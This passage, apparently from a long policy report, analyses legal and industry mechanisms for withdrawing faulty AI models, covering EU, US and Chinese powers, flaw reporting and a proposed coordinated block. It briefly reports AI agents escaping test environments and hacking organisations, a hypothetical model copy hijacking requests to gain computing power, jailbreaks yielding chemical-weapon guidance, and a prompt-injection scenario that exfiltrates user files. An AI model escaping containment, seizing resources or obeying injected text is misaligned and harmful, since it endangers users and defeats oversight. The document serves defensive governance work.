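The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and four months later it had not used them to restrict or withdraw a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. During the summer, AI agents at each company had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

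Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. The Commission may still argue that the companies assessed their risks badly. Because the case concerns incidents during testing, it may reveal little about how the Commission would withdraw a model that customers rely on.

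PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the Commission's powers over models already on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027. Until then, it could not use Article 93 against, for example, the original Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 and many people have saved.

### What companies that build on the model must do

A request under Article 93 binds only the model's provider. In the earlier example of a hospital that buys note-taking software built on a hosted model, the Commission could ask the provider to switch the model off, and the software would stop working. But the Commission could not use Article 93 to order the hospital or the software company to stop using the model.

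The Act does give such companies duties of their own if their product is "high-risk", a category that includes software for screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The maker of a high-risk product must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules. A company or hospital that uses the product must suspend its use if it has reason to think the product presents a risk, and must tell the maker and the authorities. These duties would require much of what private contracts currently do not.

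However, they are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for products such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated goods such as medical devices. Even after those dates, many products built on a foundation model will not count as high-risk.

National authorities can already order an AI product off their own market if it presents a risk and breaks the parts of the Act now in force. They must give the company a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The 2026 amendments made exceptions for two groups of products: those whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, generally supervises both groups. It can impose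 daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

Suppose a fault in one Claude model affected both Anthropic's own app and 200 European products from other companies. The AI Office could deal with the app, but national authorities would have to handle most of the 200 products. Having the Commission order Anthropic to switch off the model for all of them would be much simpler. An open-weight model can't be switched off this way, so the authorities would have to find the products and act against them one at a time.

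A company that modifies a model can legally become its provider, and would then have to answer to the Commission directly. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face would come close to that threshold.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped a model for everyone

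The Commerce Department stopped Fable with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal bases for the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

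The "deemed export" rule extends export law to foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to China. An employer can follow this rule because it knows who works in its laboratory. Anthropic could not tell which of Fable's users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

The legal definition of a foreign national excludes permanent residents, so checking passports would not have been enough to determine who could use Fable. A Canadian with a US green card could have used it, but one on a temporary work visa could not. Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction might also cover indirect use, such as an internal company tool that passed a foreign employee's question to the model.

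### Did the Commerce Department have this power?

Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. Fable's weights never left the servers, and a customer in London received only answers to questions. Mayer Brown points out that the department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over such access. The vote suggests that many legislators thought the department did not already have that power. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

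The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the department could make in its defence, that access to a model gives away the technology itself. A rival can ask a model enough questions to train its own model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The essay concludes that the legal basis for the letter was "novel and uncertain".

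The letter's licence requirement also covered foreigners from every country, including close allies, although the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible on its face, but thinks such a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the company disputed.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger largely has to show that officials went beyond the law or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which probably left the court with little to decide.

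Export controls would be a poor way to withdraw an open-weight model. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and this exemption should cover weights anyone can download. Even without the exemption, a letter to the provider would not affect copies people had already saved.

### The Pentagon's order to its own suppliers

The Pentagon used a power over a model's buyers when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. Procurement law lets the government exclude suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on its systems. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

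The designation did not require Anthropic to switch anything off. The military had to stop using Claude within six months, and contractors had to keep it out of their work for the military, but it remained available to everyone else. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a wider ban, under which military contractors could not do business with Anthropic at all. Anthropic argued that the law covered only contractors' work on defence contracts.

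The courts have given conflicting answers, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

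Although neither designation was about a faulty model, an order to users can reach copies that an order to the provider cannot. If the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using an open-weight model, the contractors would have to delete it from their own machines or risk losing their contracts. Such an order would not affect companies that do no government work.

The appeals court's reasoning also means that the government can now cite a provider's ability to change or disable its model as grounds for excluding the provider, even though that ability helps the provider deal with a fault. Together with the June 2026 memorandum against suppliers' off switches, the ruling gives companies that want military business a reason to give up control of their models, which would make safety withdrawals harder.

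### Other powers in the United States and China

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could probably force some products built on an unsafe model off the market. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, whether they developed the model or only use it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the technology wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both cases ended in settlements, and neither involved a foundation model.

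To stop a product as unfair, the FTC must show that the product causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A contested case can take years, but the FTC can ask a court for a temporary injunction.

California and New York have enacted laws on the most advanced models, but neither law lets officials order a withdrawal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The attorney general in either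 state can still use older consumer laws to ask a court to stop an illegal business practice.

China can order a company to suspend a service under its interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. If a company breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, including those that build on another company's model. A business that ran a public chatbot on its own copy of Qwen would have to obey a suspension order, but the measures generally wouldn't cover a factory that used its copy only for internal work.

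| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Addressee | Speed | Appeal | Binds deployers? | Binds holders of open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 93 | A breach or systemic risk, on the likely reading | Enough to make the measure "necessary and appropriate" | The model's provider | Probably weeks or months | Court of Justice | No, but they lose a hosted model | No |
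| EU interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage | Prima facie breach | The model's provider | Possibly days | Court of Justice | No, but they lose a hosted model | No |
| EU national order against an AI product | The product presents a risk and breaks the Act | The authority's own evaluation | The product's maker, seller or user | At most 15 working days after the order | National courts | Yes | Yes, if their product is covered |
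| US export-control letter | Risk to national security from foreign access | Officials' judgement | One named company | Immediate | Narrow court review | Not directly | Probably not |
| US supply-chain designation | Risk of sabotage or spying through a supplier | A written finding, possibly using secret evidence | Government buyers and contractors | Immediate for new purchases; six-month phase-out for Claude | Federal courts | Yes, in government work | Yes, in government work |
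| FTC order | Unfair or deceptive practice | Proof of deception or likely injury | Most companies | Months or years; faster with an injunction | Federal courts | Yes | Yes, if they are businesses |
| California and New York laws on advanced models | Failure to publish or report | Proof of a violation | Large developers | No power to order withdrawal | State courts | No | No |
| Chinese suspension order | A serious or uncorrected violation | The authority's finding | Companies serving the public in China | No fixed period | Administrative review or the courts | Yes, if they serve the public | Yes, if they serve the public |

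### Would an order have helped in 2009?

No authority ordered anyone to disable MD2. An order to VeriSign, the obvious target, would have achieved little because the company could not cancel the dangerous signature it had created. A regulator would have needed to address the developers of OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS, who worked in several countries, and then the distributors. Those developers were already willing to act, so an order would mainly have added administrative work.

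An order might have been more useful against MD5. Browser makers hesitated to stop accepting it partly because users would blame whichever browser went first. If every browser had faced the same legal deadline, none would have gained by waiting. But thousands of websites would still have needed new certificates, and a regulator might have postponed the date as Mozilla did.

### Should governments have this power?

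The best argument for a legal power is that it works on a company that refuses to act, as Anthropic did until the Commerce Department's letter arrived. An order can help a willing software company too, because the company can tell its customers that the law required it to stop using a profitable model. If the order also covers its competitors, the company doesn't lose business to them by stopping.

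In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes the case for acting first and settling the technical arguments later. If officials think foreign attackers could use a jailbreak that night, waiting several weeks for a full evaluation could do far more harm than a short interruption. This is persuasive when the suspension is short and the government has good evidence of severe harm.

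But a government can be wrong, and the fastest power in the table requires the least explanation. On the public evidence, the June shutdown was disproportionate, and Anthropic's customers had no chance to challenge it before they lost the model. The EU's ordinary procedure gives a provider time to point out mistakes, but an unsafe model could do harm in the meantime. The new interim measures may be a reasonable compromise, since the Commission would have to identify a likely breach of the law as well as an urgent danger.

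An order can also appear politically motivated. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The security concern may still have been genuine. But if companies expect orders to follow political disputes, they are more likely to resist a justified one, and customers may treat a real safety warning as part of the dispute.

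Two days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the government to have the legal power to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter came with no published standard and no independent assessment. Those safeguards seem worth having even if they delay a withdrawal by a few days, except when the danger is immediate.

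National borders limit all of these powers. The US letter took Fable away from European customers without any decision by a European authority, and Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Just Security). An EU order, by contrast, would cover only the EU market. Providers can roughly separate customers by location, which is much easier than checking their nationality. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks but kept the service running elsewhere. The Commission could therefore have a dangerous model switched off across the EU while companies in the United States continued to use it.

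## What would a shared withdrawal mechanism for AI models consist of?

A shared withdrawal mechanism would need a way to name a fault, judge the evidence, warn the companies that run the model, stop the model by default on their servers, and decide later whether it can return. Published proposals cover most of these steps, but none covers all. So far, companies have adopted more of the measures for reporting faults than of those for stopping a model.

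### The proposals that come closest

O'Brien and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan for a single provider in 2023, drawing on how companies handle computer break-ins. The provider first lists the dangers it expects, sets thresholds for acting and arranges fallbacks with customers that need uninterrupted service. It then monitors the model in use and responds if the model crosses a threshold. Responses range from blocking one user to destroying the weights. Afterwards, the provider repairs the model or retires it.

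The plan also settles in advance who may order a shutdown. In one hypothetical case, to gain computing power, a copy of a model hijacks requests meant for other copies, and from 1 am customers get answers unrelated to their questions. Complaints pass a preset limit of 3 per cent, which automatically cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the team shuts the model down without asking anyone.

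O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning competitors whose models may have the same fault, but they suspect competitors won't cooperate well without outside incentives. They don't cover open-weight models.

Other researchers have focused on getting the warning to everyone who needs it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Because a model may misbehave only some of the time, they also want the report to state how often the bad output appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and after a delay to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests subscriptions by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report marked "Llama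 3.3". Such a center could tell a cloud company that a model was faulty, but it could not make the company stop running it.

A later version of this idea is closer to the 2009 embargo. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call for an independent clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks against one standard and tells all affected developers and government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the details private for a limited time, after which the researcher could publish. This would help providers repair their safeguards, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say what should happen when a provider has no fix.

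In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which competing AI developers pause work together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the steps. Testers check new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers are told and pause work on similar models. They resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme is mainly about developing models, so it doesn't cover what a hospital that already depends on one should do.

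Several 2026 proposals would give withdrawal legal force. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with others, would require companies to build an off switch into their systems. Brookings, a policy institute, published a narrower proposal for recalling AI companion bots, arguing that a company that made its bot safer alone would lose users to more engaging competitors. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use an off switch, what it would stop and when.

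### What companies have adopted since

The main private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that it had six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. So the companies that could stop most hosted copies of a model already have a private way to talk. But sharing is voluntary, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, are not members.

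Outside researchers have a much harder time. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same problem. They built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one report into a file that many organisations' software can read. It can address the report to developers, flaw databases and CERT/CC, the centre that coordinated the DNS fix in 2008. The version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

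Barton-Cooper's experience is a good example of why such a tool is needed. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reports about such weapons, but researchers must sign agreements that may stop them from telling other affected developers. After the June 2026 shutdown, however, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks related to hacking in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement and may report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

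### The parts of a mechanism

Judging by the 2009 case, a shared withdrawal mechanism would have eight parts. Most of them exist in some form for AI models, but different organisations run them and nothing connects them.

| Part | What exists for AI models | Who runs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public identifier | Entries in several flaw databases | Non-profit groups | One number that everyone uses, with exact versions |
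| Evidence standard | A draft scale for hacking jailbreaks | Anthropic and partners | Standards for other faults, and an independent judge |
| Private notice | Voluntary sharing among six companies | Frontier Model Forum | Other developers and large deployers |
| Embargo | Terms that vary by developer | Each developer | A common time limit |
| Default block | The technical ability to stop a hosted model | Each platform | Agreement on what should trigger it |
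| Exceptions | Lists of approved customers | Each provider | Expiry dates and a shared record |
| Tested substitute | Suggested replacements | Providers | A check for the same fault |
| Conditions for return | Terms negotiated after the event | Providers, sometimes with a government | A test announced in advance |

### Naming the fault and the versions

Red Hat, Debian and others used one number, CVE-2009-2409, for the MD2 flaw. An identifier for a flaw in an AI model would serve the same purpose, but its entry would need more detail because one model can have several names. The entry should list the provider's version number, the name each cloud platform uses, the hashes of any published files and the derivatives known to have the flaw. A hospital could then ask its software supplier whether a numbered flaw affects the supplier's product, without knowing which model the product uses.

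Reports often lack this information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version and how the user reached the model, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. For models sold in Europe, regulators could add a field for the file hashes to the standard form in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which providers use to describe their models, partly for companies that build on them.

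CERT/CC is a sensible candidate to issue the numbers because it already coordinates responses to software flaws and can receive FLARE-AI reports. It would have to accept reports of faults that involve no attacker, such as a model that gives wrong drug doses.

### Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Anthropic's draft severity scale is the most developed standard, but it only covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the scale's design to the scoring system that companies use for ordinary software flaws. IT Brief New Zealand gives Anthropic's example of how a score can change over time. A model that found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, before it became public would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it now gives them no extra help because ordinary scanners can find it too.

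This makes sense for hacking, but when a model gives wrong drug doses, the question is how often it does so and whether patients would be safer without it. A standard for such faults could require an outside tester to reproduce the fault, publish how often it occurs, and say whether a milder measure, such as turning off one feature, would be enough.

Anthropic has also proposed a much higher standard for government action. Its confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained, would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A high threshold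 is reasonable when the government overrules a company, but this one would be far too high for voluntary withdrawal, because a model likely to kill ten patients would stay in use.

A rival could report a flaw to damage a competitor. Amazon, whose report led to the June shutdown, sells its own models as well as Anthropic's, although it also stood to lose money. A self-interested report can still be true, so the coordinator should accept and test it. The coordinator should also record who made the report and run the same test on that company's models, because a rival gains little by reporting a flaw that its own models share.

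Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that providers currently grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules, and look better if they rate a jailbreak as minor. Providers should therefore be able to respond to the evidence but not decide the grade.

### Private notice and a short embargo

According to ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's model could need hours or days just to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A coordinator would keep a list of people at each cloud company and large deployer who can answer at any hour and have the authority to stop a model.

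The more people receive a warning, the more likely it is to leak. In 2008 the details of the DNS flaw became public 13 days after the vendors released their fix. The DNS vendors had to understand the flaw to repair it, but a cloud company can block a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The notice can therefore be limited to the identifier, the affected versions and the hour of the block, while the provider and the testers keep the method of exploiting the model to themselves. Attackers would still learn from a leak which model to examine, but not how to exploit it.

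The drawback is that cloud companies would have to trust the coordinator's judgement for a few days, whereas in 2009 anyone could check the case against MD2. A compromise would be to let one or two outside experts at each cloud company see the evidence under a secrecy agreement that ends on a fixed date.

FLARE-AI avoids another kind of leak by not storing reports on its servers, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to attackers. A coordinator would need to keep the evidence while it tests a model, but it could delete the working attack afterwards.

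The embargo should be much shorter than the MD2 one, which lasted about three weeks. Nobody could carry out the MD2 attack at the time, but many people can try a jailbreak the day they hear of it. Software vendors often ask for months because they need to write and test a repair. A hosted model takes minutes to stop, so three days would usually be enough to check the evidence and warn hospitals and emergency services. If people are already being harmed, there should be no embargo.

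### A default block

In 2009 the library developers disabled MD2 by default, so the change applied even to users who did nothing. For a hosted model, each cloud platform and routing service would do the equivalent by refusing requests for a listed version unless the customer had an exception. Platforms already have the technical means to do this, so they mainly need a rule for when to do it and a contract clause that allows it.

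For open-weight models, the closest equivalent to OpenSSL is the software that loads and runs the weights, such as the popular free programs vLLM and llama.cpp. Their developers could add a list of withdrawn files and have the program compute a model's hash before starting it. If the hash was on the list, the program would stop and display the reason, and an administrator could override the block with a setting, as with NSS. This would catch unmodified copies on machines whose owners install updates. It would miss fine-tuned and quantized copies unless someone had listed their hashes separately, and a determined user could remove the check. The developers may also not want to decide which models people can run on their own computers.

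Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives some reason to put the block in the platform or the software instead of in the model. A user who fine-tunes a model can remove controls inside it, but controls on the platform can survive. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15. Most of these methods depend on the cooperation of the company running the model.

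#### Could the platforms break competition law?

AI companies could break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to stop selling a model. US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit supply without considering the reasons for them. Even when courts do consider the reasons, safety may not count. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

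Felstead applies these rules to coordinated pausing and finds that the risk depends on the design. It is lowest when each developer decides for itself, because there is no agreement to challenge. It is higher when every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest under a formal pact. The terms that make a pact work, such as a duty to notify and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies made one.

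A provider that withdraws its own model faces much less legal risk. When Anthropic asked Amazon to stop serving Fable, it was a supplier instructing its distributor about its own product. The difficult case is an open-weight model whose provider objects to the withdrawal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models, so a joint decision to drop a competitor's model would look suspicious. Each should read the coordinator's published findings, decide alone and record its reasons. The coordinator should not be able to punish a platform that disagrees. Separate decisions are legally safer, but one platform may keep the model, and routing services could then send everyone's requests there.

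Better official guidance would help. The US government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked that the new guidelines cover AI safety. Felstead thinks a law requiring companies to stop would largely remove the problem, but he does not expect one soon.

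#### Would attackers go after the off switch?

They probably would if one button could stop a model everywhere. A related idea is to build the switch into AI chips, which would stop working without a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) attributes one version to the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. Slashdot quotes a warning that criminals might learn to use the switch in a similar plan. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this objection furthest.

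The coordinator needs only to publish a signed list of withdrawn models, which each platform applies on its own servers. Two organisations should have to sign each entry, so that stealing one key would not be enough to forge one, and a platform should telephone the provider before blocking a model that many customers use. An attacker who got past these checks could still cause a serious outage, but the weights would be intact, and the platforms could restore the service within minutes of discovering the fraud. An attack on a chip licence could be harder to undo, because it might disable the hardware needed to run any replacement.

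### Exceptions, substitutes and return

Some customers will need to keep using the model after it is withdrawn. Each exception should name the customer, the permitted use and an end date, and the coordinator should keep a record of it. NSS let administrators turn MD2 back on with a setting that never expired, which did little harm because few people needed MD2, but a model's withdrawal would fail if half of its customers had permanent exceptions.

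Exceptions can also help an attacker. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a provider considers keeping its model available to approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. An exception is therefore safer when the fault is an occasional mistake than when someone can exploit it.

The coordinator could test whether the three or four most likely substitutes have the same fault and include the results in its notice. Each deployer would still have to check that the substitute works in its own product.

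Unlike MD2, which never came back, a withdrawn AI model can return once it is repaired. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to check the repaired model first, with an "extremely high bar" if the fault could cause a catastrophe. They also advise providers to exclude emergency withdrawals from their uptime guarantees, since a provider that owes refunds for every lost hour may restore a dangerous model too early. The coordinator should publish the test for the model's return at the start of the withdrawal, so that neither the provider nor a government can change the conditions later. The repaired model should have a new version number so that people can tell it from the faulty one.

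The mechanism should also include a way to end a mistaken withdrawal. If the coordinator has not published enough evidence within, say, 14 days, the block should lapse unless the provider wants to keep it.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider offers version 3 of a model through two cloud platforms, A and B. A hospital group runs a copy on its own servers, and anyone can download the weights. A researcher finds that a hidden sentence in an emailed document can make the model send a user's private files to a stranger.

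The timetable assumes that the mechanism exists and the provider cooperates. The times and test results are invented.

| Time | Who acts | Authority | Where version 3 still runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The researcher reports the flaw, and the coordinator tells the provider | The coordinator's published rules | Everywhere |
| Hour 8 | Testers reproduce the attack in 43 of 50 attempts, and the coordinator assigns a number | The same rules | Everywhere |
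| Hour 12 | The provider decides to withdraw version 3 and warns both clouds and the hospital group | Its rights over its own service, and notice clauses in its contracts | Everywhere |
| Hour 24 | Cloud A blocks version 3 and offers version 2 | A withdrawal clause in its contract with the provider | Cloud B, the hospital group and downloaded copies |
| Hour 31 | Cloud B blocks version 3 | The emergency exception in its customer terms | The hospital group and downloaded copies |
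| Hour 32 | The coordinator publishes the entry, and the main model-sharing site removes the files | The coordinator's rules and the site's own terms | The hospital group and saved copies |
| Day 3 | The hospital group stops the model from reading outside documents and records a 30-day exception | Its control of its own servers | The hospital group, with limits, and saved copies |
| Week 2 | Developers of the software that runs open weights add the files to their default block | Their control of their own code | The hospital group, and copies that the update misses |
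| Week 4 | The hospital group moves to version 2 | Its own decision, and the end of its exception | Copies that the update misses |
| Week 6 | Version 3.1 passes the published test, and both clouds offer it | The conditions for return | Copies that the update misses |

The testers also try the attack on two possible substitutes. It works in one of 50 attempts on version 2 and in 38 of 50 on a popular rival. Without that test, many customers would probably have moved to the rival and remained exposed. One success in 50 is still too many for a product that reads strangers' emails unattended, so the coordinator advises customers to add a human check.

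The weakest part of the timetable is the seven-hour gap between the two clouds' withdrawals. When Cloud A's customers lose the model at hour 24, this effectively reveals the secret, and attackers can start looking for the flaw on Cloud B. Cloud B's contract has no clause for a safety withdrawal, so the model stays available there while lawyers check whether the emergency exception applies. If both contracts had the clause, both clouds could withdraw the model at the same hour, as the DNS vendors tried to act on the same day.

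The hospital group has a reason to wait, because it uses the model to summarise patients' records and its staff could not take over that work in a day. Cutting the model off from outside documents removes the route for the attack and keeps most of the benefit. The provider could not have made this choice because it has no access to the servers.

#### What if the provider refuses?

The timetable then stops at hour 12. The coordinator can send its findings to the cloud providers, and either could block the model under its own terms, but might hesitate for fear of angering a supplier or facing a competition claim. When the embargo ends, the coordinator publishes its findings without the attack, and customers can then leave on their own.

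A government might order a withdrawal, but a European interim measure or another US export-control letter would go to the provider, so the hospital group's copy would keep running. Without such an order, the mechanism relies on persuasion, as the disabling of MD2 did in 2009, and a provider with a profitable model will be harder to persuade than the developers of OpenSSL were.

#### The copies that remain

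By week 6, most people still running version 3 either saved the files and do not update their software, or use a derivative that nobody has listed. It is better to prevent such copies than to deal with them afterward. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of the most advanced models to offer them only as a hosted service at first, and to publish the weights only after enough time has passed without serious problems. If the provider in the example had waited to publish the weights until after the researcher's report, the withdrawal would have reached everyone except the hospital group. However, waiting can also make faults harder to find, since researchers outside the company often need the weights to find them.

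Withdrawing the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that problems such as biased decisions can outlast the system that caused them, and proposes a procedure for tracing and correcting them. In this example, each deployer should search its records for files that the model sent to unknown addresses, and tell the people affected. The clouds should therefore keep the relevant logs when they block the model, even logs they would normally delete.

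#### Would frequent withdrawals drive companies to open weights?

Some companies would probably switch from hosted models to downloaded ones. A deployer that loses its hosted model twice in a year has a good reason to want one that nobody can take away. The June 2026 shutdown prompted discussion of open models and national control of AI, according to Resilient Cyber, and governments from Canada to Europe were already trying to depend less on American technology, according to Just Security. If enough deployers switched, using the mechanism would have made it less effective, because each withdrawal would reach fewer of them.

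Providers can reduce this effect by withdrawing models rarely and using milder measures first. In the example, both clouds might have been able to block outside documents, as the hospital group did, and leave the rest of the service running. Companies would also have less reason to leave if they got a tested substitute on the day of the block and a refund for the interruption. An open-weight model also has drawbacks, because its deployer must learn about and repair new faults without the provider's help. But a company that cares most about continuity may still choose one, however effective the mechanism for hosted models is.
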